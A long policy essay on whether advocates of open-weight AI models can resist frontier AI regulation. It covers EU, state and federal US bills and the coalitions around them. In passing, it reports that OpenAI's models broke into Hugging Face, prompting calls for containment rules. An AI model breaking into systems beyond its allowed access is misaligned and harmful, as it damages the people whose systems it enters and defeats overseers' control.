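If companies are the main force behind open weights, resistance to regulation should fade when their interests change, for example when a publisher of open models decides to sell its best model instead of releasing the weights. Resistance driven mainly by home users should survive a change of policy at any one company.

Mistral provides a partial test of whether a company that closes a model will keep supporting open weights. In 2023 it was known for publishing its models, and it lobbied to weaken the European Union's planned rules for general-purpose AI. In February 2024, soon after negotiators agreed on lighter duties for open-source models, it launched its best model, Mistral Large, without releasing the weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some European legislators felt misled. But Mistral went on publishing other models, including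 later versions of Large, and was among the first to sign the 2026 letter.

Meta has also become more cautious. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward", but a year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it published. Meta nevertheless signed the letter. Four days later Zuckerberg argued for making "personal superintelligence" broadly available, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Meta could do that without releasing open weights, by offering everyone a powerful assistant through its apps.

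These cases suggest that companies rarely renounce openness, but that their public support doesn't reliably predict what they would do in a hard fight. OpenAI signed the letter within days of warning officials about open models. Signing demands little, like filing a witness slip in Illinois, so Hill's argument about more demanding action applies to companies too. Better evidence would be a company turning down a profitable compromise to protect other people's right to publish.

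Many signatories may care more about the price of closed models than about any principle. If OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices to match Kimi's, companies like Lindy and DoorDash would have much less reason to object to a restriction. Nvidia would still want as many customers as possible, but it also sells chips to closed-model companies, so it could accept most settlements.

### Gun makers pay for gun rights too

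Defenders of the citizen view can reply that gun makers give money to the NRA and have their own trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, yet nobody concludes that gun owners don't care. Company money can pay for lawyers and advertising, while members supply the letters and votes that worry senators. Bouton and colleagues found that spending on gun lobbying was tiny compared with that on finance or health, so company money is unlikely to explain the movement's success by itself.

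Unlike open-model users, gun owners have punished a company for compromising. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, one of the largest American gun makers, agreed with the Clinton administration to fit safety locks and impose stricter rules on its dealers. The NRA accused it of surrendering, customers boycotted it, and its British owner sold the company the next year for a small fraction of the purchase price. No other large gun maker made a similar agreement. If Hugging Face agreed to screen the models people upload, its users might be just as angry, but they could simply download from another site.

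Companies could still turn some of these users into activists. Ollama and LM Studio could show a warning about a bill to everyone who opens their programs. Internet companies did something similar in January 2012 to defeat the Stop Online Piracy Act. Wikipedia closed its English site for a day, Google collected about seven million signatures, and congressional leaders shelved the bill two days later.

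TikTok tried the same method in March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill to force its Chinese owner to sell it. A message in the app urged users to call their representatives, and the calls overwhelmed some offices. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that day, and it became law the following month. Some members said the calls had only shown them how much influence a Chinese-owned company had over Americans. A campaign to save Kimi would face the same suspicion, but one for American open-weight models would have a better chance of repeating the 2012 success.

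## The case that advocates change rules but do not stop them

Connecticut's home-schoolers got the most burdensome part of a bill removed, but the rest became law over their objections. A third view of open-weight politics is that this will be the usual result. Legislators would respond to pressure from companies or home users by adding exemptions and size thresholds, but would still regulate the largest developers.

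This view would be wrong if resistance blocked frontier laws outright, or if the laws passed only after losing every provision that would constrain an open release. In the second case, the advocates would have stopped the part they cared about.

### Europe's exemption

The European Parliament's version of the AI Act, adopted in June 2023, applied its duties for foundation models (general models that other products are built on) to both open-source and closed releases. Developers would have had to assess a model's risks, document the model and register it before release. In July, Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI and other organisations asked for lighter duties. In November, the French, German and Italian governments went further and proposed replacing binding rules with codes of conduct, which suited Mistral.

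The final EU AI Act of 2024 excuses open-source developers from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. The developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Models that pose systemic risk get no exemption, and their developers must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, nearly four times the level at which the law presumes systemic risk, so the best open-weight models of 2024 were already over the threshold.

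The European Union's definition of "open source" narrows the exemption further. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that the exemption excludes models that make money for their developers. The European Commission's guidelines also rule out licences that require a separate agreement with large users. Llama's and Kimi K3's licences both have such a term, so many of the models that hobbyists call open would not qualify.

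Qiu and colleagues also modelled how an exemption affects what companies release. They treat openness as a scale from fully closed to fully open, and the regulator decides how open a model must be to qualify for the exemption. A developer that qualifies avoids a fixed regulatory cost but earns less from selling access. If compliance costs $10 million, a developer that would lose $4 million in sales by opening its model will open it, while one that would lose $200 million will pay to stay closed. A developer may also open its model only as far as the exemption requires. In this analysis, developers of stronger systems generally prefer to keep them closed, so the exemption should mainly benefit weaker models, which a compute threshold would often spare anyway.

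### California's veto and the law that followed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models of similar ability. The bill required developers to be able to shut down a model, including copies and modified versions, unless they could certify in advance that it would lack hazardous capabilities. Developers who publish a model's weights can't shut down the copies other people have downloaded, so the members of r/LocalLLaMA who objected to the shutdown clause were right about the original bill.

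Wiener then amended the bill, partly in response to open-source developers. He limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control and excluded models that cost less than $100 million to train. In August he also exempted start-ups that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model. Other amendments, several requested by Anthropic, removed a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred.

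The effective ban on open release was gone, but publishing weights would still have been legally risky. A developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and cheaply modified versions of it from causing catastrophic harm, which is hard to show when anyone can remove the safeguards. Meta, Google, OpenAI, several investors and a group of California Democrats in Congress continued to oppose the bill.

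Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Hobbyists had little reason to welcome this objection, because a law that addressed it would cover the models they run at home.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires all frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law has no shutdown duty and does not make developers liable for other people's modifications, but it also has no exemption for open weights. The statute, reproduced by the legal reference site Counsel Stack, defines deploying a model as making it available to others "for use, modification"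 and similar purposes, which includes publishing the weights.

The veto therefore delayed regulation by a year and changed its content. SB 53 requires so little that open developers had little reason to fight it. Bullock notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that companies can comply by publishing documents that cover the required topics without saying much, as he thinks xAI has done.

### New York and Illinois

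New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered expensive models distilled from frontier ones. The prohibition would have affected open-weight models most, because users can remove their safeguards.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature replace most of it with language close to California's. The new version dropped the prohibition but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, 72 hours rather than 15 days. The wider technology industry had also fought the bill, and the White House was threatening states that regulated AI, so open-weight advocates can claim only part of the credit.

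Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds yearly outside audits. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the three state laws share most of their definitions and duties. Opponents have not stopped frontier AI laws from spreading between states, and the latest is in some respects the most demanding, but none of the three laws lets a state forbid a release.

### Washington before the 2026 bills

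In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department whether the government should restrict widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, received more than 300 comments and reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. This was close to what most advocates of openness had asked for, though the report did not rule out later restrictions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his AI plan that July encouraged open-weight models.

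Some members of Congress wanted to go further, but neither of the two bills described here became law. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, in the AGORA collection of AI laws, expressly counted releasing an open-source model as deploying it. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a 2025 bill would have created a federal testing programme and barred developers that did not comply from any deployment, "including open-source release".

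Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, made approval before release a more serious possibility. Its hacking ability alarmed the Trump administration, and Bullock reports that senior officials considered licensing frontier models much as the government licenses drugs. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, instead set up a voluntary programme that lets developers give the government a model before its public release. The National Security Agency leads the testing of these models' hacking abilities. A developer of open-weight models can legally ignore the programme.

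The order set up a voluntary programme but did not rule out compulsion. The same month, the administration used existing export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft in the same month. It would have written much of the state laws into federal law and, for three years, overridden state rules on developing AI models. It did not exempt open weights, but its definition of a frontier developer excluded companies with revenue of $50 million or less.

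Other parts of the draft aimed to support and study open source. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the text of the draft, includes sections on helping the maintainers of critical open-source software and on the security of model weights. IAPP's *A View from DC* describes the draft's cybersecurity studies as focused on open-source models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework so far, but he opposed its broad override of state law and could not tell what would happen to a developer whose precautions proved inadequate.

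On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It overrides state law on fewer subjects, but permanently. It also lets the government suspend models, which partly answers Bullock's question.

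### What the FRONTIER Act would require of an open release

The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) include open-weight and open-source models, though the act never mentions them by name. To "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer that published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would therefore have to issue a transparency report that includes the results of its risk assessments. If the developer had previously offered the model only as a service, publishing the weights could count as a "substantial modification" and require a new report.

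The developer may publish the report at the same time as the weights. None of this requires approval before release, the part of Anthropic's testing proposal that David Sacks disliked.

Heavier duties depend on a developer's size over the previous three years. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending must publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending must also hire a licensed independent verifier. Meta and Amazon would probably be in the top group, while Mistral and Moonshot probably would not.

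The June draft would have required verifiers for all large developers, so the July bill is easier on middle-sized companies that publish weights. It is harder on the smallest developers, because it drops the $50 million revenue floor for frontier developers. A non-profit that trained a large enough model would now have to produce transparency and incident reports.

Two phrases adapt the bill to open releases. Developers must protect only "nonpublic" weights from theft. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This is a marginal-risk test with a fixed baseline, so a developer could not excuse dangerous information on the grounds that an earlier open-weight model also supplied it. However, the same definition counts help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer might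 argue that a rival's downloadable model had already made that help available.

The emergency order is the power that would affect open weights most. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Violations would bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

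By default, an order would cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, as well as later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. That might include a hosting site that kept offering the weights, but it would not include a hobbyist who had already downloaded them and worked alone.

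An order would also tend to come too late. Since the transparency report may come out at the same time as the weights, the secretary might hear of the danger only on the day of release, when copies would already be spreading. Verifiers would usually know sooner and would have to refer an imminent danger to the secretary within 72 hours. But only the largest developers need to hire a verifier.

The bill would protect open-weight models in one respect. It would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that wanted to block Kimi on that ground would have to follow the procedure, but it could still give a different reason, such as distillation or Chinese espionage.

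Start-ups that fine-tune very large open-weight models have a more specific worry, because the bill counts the computing power used in the "original training run" as well as in any later fine-tuning. If a court counted Moonshot's training towards a start-up's total, a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning could make the start-up a frontier developer. The definition of a developer suggests that Moonshot's training would not count, because it refers to whoever trained the model with that much computing power, but the text could be clearer. The problem resembles the clause in H.R. 6 that might have covered home schools by accident, and this bill's sponsors would lose nothing by correcting it.

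Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, makes the opposite criticism: that the bill lets the developer weigh the benefits against the risks and decide whether to release a dangerous model. The bill's wording supports this, since a safety framework must explain how the developer decides whether to deploy a model, and the verifier judges whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The government can intervene only when the danger is imminent.

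LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. A month later one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was still seeking a committee vote in September. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that he also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The bill had not become law by mid-October, when a rival proposal leaked.

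### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that could be much harder on open releases. In September Stan reported that it would make developers of the most advanced models design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block a release, though a company could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, and they had not published any text. If open-weight advocates defeated the release veto while the rest of the bill passed, that would contradict the third view, because they would have stopped the rule that mattered most to them. If the veto passed with an exemption only for models behind the frontier, the view would be right.

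Anthropic's draft bill, a leaked copy of which Politico published on 16 October, would make it hard to block a model's release. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model was dangerous, and the judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves. After criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the section on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address other problems.

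Anthropic had refused to sign the open-weights letter, but its proposed rule would rarely stop an open release, because a court case would probably be even slower than an emergency order. Hashim attributes the draft's caution to the government's treatment of Anthropic's models. If he is right, open-weight developers would benefit from a concession that a closed-model company designed for itself.

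Democrats have proposed stricter measures, including the House draft on liability. By contrast, the House bill to promote American open models would give part of the open-weight constituency government support instead of an exemption.

### The record so far

| Measure | Early demand on open releases | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Same duties as closed foundation models | Partial exemption, except for systemic risk | Law since 2024 |
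| SB 1047 | Ability to shut down copies and modified versions | Limited to copies the developer controls; cheap fine-tuning spared | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Disclosure, as for closed models | No exemption added | Law since 2025 |
| RAISE Act | No deployment at unreasonable risk | Replaced by disclosure | Signed in 2025 |
| Federal report on weights | Possible restrictions | Monitoring recommended | Published in 2024 |
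| Executive Order 14409 | Officials had discussed licensing | Voluntary testing | In force since June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure; verifiers for all large developers | Verifiers for the largest only; emergency orders added | In committee when last reported |
| Senate draft | Government could block a release | Still under negotiation | No text by mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | Court order needed to block a model | Revisions promised | Leaked in October 2026 |
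| House bill on open models | None; promotes American models | None known | Under consideration |

The third view is right that governments have kept regulating frontier developers, but it is less accurate about exemptions. Of these measures, only the European law expressly exempts open models. American legislators have relied on size thresholds and treated open and closed releases alike above them, which they can do because the duties that passed mostly require disclosure. Prohibitions and shutdown requirements would have affected open releases most, and every American proposal to impose them has so far lost those parts, failed or remained a draft. The advocates have therefore got more of what they wanted than one would guess from the number of new laws.

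### Did the advocates cause the changes?

A change that suits open-weight developers may not be due to their advocates, especially if closed companies would have wanted it too. Every developer gained when Wiener removed the planned state agency from SB 1047, so that amendment is poor evidence of the advocates' influence. Limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control mainly helped those who publish weights, as did the European exemption. By this standard, the advocates did win some changes of their own, but only a few, and these took little away from what legislators were trying to achieve.

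Thresholds are even weaker evidence of advocates' influence. From its first version, before any hobbyist had complained, SB 1047 covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations or models of similar ability. Legislators were worried about the most powerful models and did not want to inspect people's personal computers. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but could not lower it without a new law, which would give hobbyists lasting protection without their having to campaign for it.

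The FRONTIER Act's text is dated 22 July, the day the start-ups wrote to President Trump and two days before Jensen Huang shared the industry's letter, so neither letter can explain why the bill has no approval requirement. Earlier private lobbying might explain it, but so might Obernolte's long-standing preference for light regulation.

### Comments sent to federal agencies

Written comments are easier to trace than private meetings. Agencies must usually invite them before making a rule, and anyone can submit one. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,698 comments sent to ten federal agencies in response to 40 AI-related notices. They excluded 10,452 comments under two pages long, at least 8,327 of them from individuals, as well as duplicates from mass campaigns and some unusable files. Businesses had written the largest share of the 2,664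 comments that remained.

The researchers used AI models to extract the sources that each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, while individuals cited 38% fewer. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Businesses were therefore not flooding regulators with research through comments, though they have other channels, such as lobbying and testimony.

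The study measured what people submitted, not whether it changed anything, and many of the notices have not led to a rule. Research on other subjects suggests that comments usually have modest influence. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to reject it, which helps them defend the rule in court. Tran and colleagues also cite work finding that businesses have more influence than other commenters and that mass campaigns have very little.

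Home-schoolers' methods would therefore work badly on an agency. A legislator who receives 40,000 identical messages learns something about the next election, but an official writing a rule wants data and legal arguments. Open-weight developers are better able to supply these than forum members, and BSA or Hugging Face can pay people to do it.

This would matter a great deal if the FRONTIER Act passed. The bill would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to define "substantial modification" through public comment, and that definition would determine when publishing a model's weights requires a new risk assessment.

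## The case that a larger coalition can prevail

Like open-weight advocates, parents, musicians, governors and union leaders write to Congress about AI, and many of them want more regulation. Gun owners' advantage depends on the opposing majority voting on other issues. If supporters of AI rules cared as much as open-weight advocates do, a legislator would lose votes whichever side she took. That is roughly the situation on abortion, where Bouton and colleagues found that senators kept to their positions as elections approached.

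The best evidence for this view is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on 1 July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

### How the 2025 moratorium failed

The R Street Institute suggested in 2024 that Congress stop the states from regulating AI while it wrote national rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Hardly anyone noticed, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later admitted she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. The White House and the leaders of both chambers supported the moratorium, and it was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

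A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but it may not include provisions unrelated to the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal grants. Axios (2025) reported that this backfired because opponents could warn that a state that regulated AI might lose its share of a $42 billion broadband programme as well as $500 million meant for AI.

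Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Accountable Tech and Public Citizen started a petition that had more than 25,000 signatures by 4 June, according to Axios, and more than 60,000 two weeks later, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025). State officials also objected, including legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy.

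On Sunday 29 June, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican critic in the Senate, made a deal with Cruz to shorten it from ten years to five and exempt state laws on child safety and on copying performers' voices. That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work. Any law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems was still at risk under the text (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

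On Monday morning Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, went on Steve Bannon's programme *War Room* to urge viewers to call their senators about this "AI amnesty". According to Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Davis later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also called Blackburn to promise his audience's support if she abandoned the deal. She did so that evening, then filed an amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, to remove the moratorium altogether.

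Two other Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, already opposed the moratorium. With Blackburn and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, that made 50 votes, one short of a majority. Susan Collins of Maine was the 51st. Davis had asked Trump's staff to keep the president out of it, and Trump said nothing. After four in the morning the other Republicans, including Cruz, gave up, and only Thom Tillis, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep the moratorium.

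The margin exaggerates the coalition's strength, because most Republicans switched once they expected to lose. The House similarly voted 424 to 1 in 1994, when few members wanted to defend a clause that had angered home-schoolers. The number of activists was also modest. The 9,000 contacts came to 90 per senator, and the 60,000 signatures came to about one for every 5,700 Americans, while Illinois home-schoolers and their allies filed about one slip for every 310 state residents. The callers in 2025 succeeded because they reached a wavering senator on the day she was deciding, and because governors of her party agreed with them.

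People disagree about who changed Blackburn's mind. Republican staff credited Bannon and Davis, but her office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives much of the credit to ARI, LawAI and Encode, another AI safety group. Since the legal analysis and the calls reached her within a day of each other, nobody can separate their effects. She also had her own reasons. Nashville's music industry had championed one of the laws at risk, and five weeks later she announced that she was running for governor.

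The coalition then defeated a second attempt to pass the moratorium, this time in a defence bill. UnHerd (2025) described that attempt in November as an effort to "smuggle" the moratorium through. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to challenge state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

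In all of these fights, the coalition was trying to block a change. It was defending the states' existing power to legislate, so it had the same advantage that gun owners usually have. A federal law on frontier models would be harder to pass, because its supporters would need 60 Senate votes instead of 51.

### What each partner wants

| Group | Main aim | Intensity so far | Position on open weights |
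|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and child-safety groups | Safe chatbots, no sexual deepfakes | Very strong among bereaved parents | Seldom raised |
| Unions | Protection of jobs | Strong, but they have many other issues | None evident |
| Creators | Control of their voices, faces and work | Strong where the industry is large | Object to copying by any developer |
| State officials | Power to pass their own laws | Strong when Congress threatens it | Varies by state |
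| Religious and populist conservatives | Less power for big technology companies | Strong, with an audience that calls senators | Divided |
| Opponents of data centres | Lower electricity bills, fewer local projects | Strong near proposed sites | None evident |
| AI safety groups | Tests and limits for dangerous models | Very strong, but few people | Want the rules to cover them |
| Employees of AI companies | The means to slow AI development | Many signatures, little sacrifice | Not mentioned in their letter |
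| Security hawks | Keeping China behind | Strong among officials | Object mainly to Chinese models |
| Closed-model companies | National rules, less copying of their models | Well funded | Want equal testing, deny seeking a ban |

Bereaved parents may care more than anyone else in the debate. Megan Garcia of Florida, who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote to senators in 2025 that the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity". Her complaint is about a service that a company runs. Child-safety groups have a reason to object to open weights, since offenders run open image models on their own computers to make sexual images of children. But those models are too small for a frontier law to cover, and a law that did cover them would affect the hobbyists whom legislators usually want to spare.

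Unions and opponents of data centres enlarge the coalition without bringing objections to open weights. The Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, called the moratorium "a disaster for communities and working people", according to The Dallas Express. A later petition appealed to both groups by warning about lost jobs and rising electricity bills as well as harm to children. It gathered 25,000 signatures, including more than 3,000 from the districts of the three Democrats who lead their party's AI commission in the House, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*. An average of more than a thousand signatures per district could interest a member of Congress, but the signatories asked for state laws to be protected, and a member could agree to that without committing to regulate model weights.

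On the conservative side, Bannon told Nguyen that he opposed "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people", naming Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and David Sacks. People who share that view might welcome models that anybody can run. *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, similarly presented federal regulation as a threat to open-source competitors. Yet Hawley, who is just as hostile to large technology companies, joined a Democrat in 2025 to propose the testing bill that expressly covered open-source releases. Populists have no agreed position on open weights, so either side could still win them over.

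AI safety groups are the coalition partners most likely to insist that regulation cover open models, but some of their proposals would barely affect those models. According to index.vn, ARI asked the Trump administration to make pre-release security reviews a condition of government contracts. That condition would not affect the open-weight developer Moonshot, which has no such contracts. The administration's voluntary review programme apparently excludes open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) criticises this omission.

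Security hawks have more influence with the executive branch. In July 2026, officials were weighing limits on Chinese models, according to PPC Land and others. Some hawks have asked for broader limits. Transformer reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, proposed in 2025 to keep weights "physically and legally under US control". Taken literally, his proposal would also rule out publishing American weights, though most hawks would rather promote American open models.

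Closed-model companies are unreliable partners. Amodei attacked the moratorium in the New York Times, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, while Altman had complained to Cruz about having to follow 50 different sets of rules. When the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, the company called the order disproportionate and said other models had the same ability. The Next Web observed that open-weight advocates made the same argument a month later. After that experience, Anthropic is unlikely to campaign for a broad government veto over releases.

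### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, four days after the industry's open-weights letter, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. Competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for managing the pace of frontier AI development, without asking anybody to slow down yet.

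The statement had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduces a count from that evening: 546 signatories at Anthropic (about 10% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 at Google (about 2%). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, according to Fortune (2026).

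The Hugging Face break-in had become public a week earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had made OpenAI pause its own training.

The statement is mixed evidence of how strongly its signatories feel. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so their employees risked little by signing, and it requested little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz replied that so many people could sign because the wording was mild. The signatories are far too few to matter as voters, but a senator may find it hard to dismiss a warning from the people who build the technology.

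The statement does not mention open weights, and some signatories work for companies that had just signed the letter defending open weights. But pacing would bring the two causes into conflict. If the closed companies paused for six months, an open-weight developer three months behind could catch up and perhaps overtake them. An agreement would also have to bind developers such as Moonshot and Meta, and someone would have to decide whether a developer could publish a model strong enough to help others race ahead. The employees did not have to answer that question because they were asking only for tools.

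### Where the coalition splits

Open-weight advocates can appeal to anyone who fears concentrated power. The July 2026 letter argues that relying on a few closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers", and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems. The argument is sound, though limited, but Microsoft and Meta, which both signed the letter, are awkward advocates for it. Both had wanted the moratorium that Bannon's audience helped to defeat. Start-ups and hobbyists would be more persuasive.

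An exemption could also divide the coalition. Transformer sees the moratorium's defeat as more a victory for critics of technology companies than for AI safety, and thinks the Senate would have passed a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks, such as SB 1047. Blackburn's conduct supports this. She accepted a deal that would have blocked such laws, then left it when its protection for children and performers proved doubtful. A senator like her might agree to exempt open weights in exchange for strong rules on chatbots. But Transformer made its assessment a year before the Hugging Face break-in, and senators may now take extreme risks more seriously.

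The deepest disagreement is over preemption, or whether federal law should override state law on the same subject. Closed-model companies want one national rule, while many of their partners in opposing the moratorium want states to remain free to make their own laws. Even the organisers of the petitions disagree. Accounting Today's *Senate strikes AI provision from tax bill* reports that ARI's president, Brad Carson, said after the 2025 vote that freezing state laws "without a serious replacement" was hopeless. This implies that he might accept a good replacement. Public Citizen's J.B. Branch later said that Congress should preempt the states "under no circumstances".

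A larger coalition has already obstructed federal bills. Unions and consumer advocates attacked the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, and House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The Senate draft would also override state laws, as Stan reported. Talks on it had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said a committee could not vote on the bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

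Preemption is the main thing Congress can offer the industry in return for accepting stricter rules, so a frontier law becomes harder to pass as the coalition gets better at blocking preemption. In late November, trade groups were still arguing for a single rulebook while Congress considered a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

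### Ways to counter an intense minority

**Sympathetic members can win exemptions.** In 2010 Congress was about to tighten food-safety rules after several outbreaks of food poisoning. Small farmers and their customers protested that the paperwork would ruin the farms. Senator Jon Tester, himself a farmer, won an exemption for farms with sales under $500,000 that sold mostly to local buyers. The bill passed the Senate 73 to 25. Large growers were furious, because food from small farms can also carry germs, and some of their associations withdrew their support.

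A frontier law could spare hobbyists in the same way, so that large developers would have to oppose it without their most appealing allies. But hobbyists rely on large developers for new models, whereas small farms could operate without large ones. The exemption would therefore work best with a rule that gives developers more duties but still lets them release their models.

Supporters of regulation need more people to care about the issue. Polls suggest that most Americans already want AI regulated, though some of the questions are leading. For example, 81% of voters endorsed the statement that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

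The campaign against drunk driving is one case in which a larger coalition prevailed. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter in 1980, and its members told legislators and reporters about the children they had lost. In 1984 Congress passed a law withholding some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. President Reagan signed it, although he had preferred to leave the matter to the states. Every state had complied by 1988. The law mostly burdened people aged 18 to 20, who seldom voted, so the opposition was weaker than gun owners would have been.

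Parents such as Garcia could do the same for AI. But their stories make people care about chatbots and children, and legislators can respond to that without regulating open weights.

**A larger coalition can build a group of single-issue supporters.** The day after the Sandy Hook murders in 2012, Shannon Watts, a mother in Indiana, started a Facebook group that became Moms Demand Action. It gave supporters of gun control an identity they had lacked, as mothers protecting their children, much as the NRA had given gun owners one. Volunteers in red shirts began to fill hearings that only gun owners used to attend. In 2014 the group joined Michael Bloomberg's organisation of mayors to form Everytown for Gun Safety, and he promised $50 million. Everytown copied the NRA's methods by sending candidates questionnaires and telling supporters which candidates to trust.

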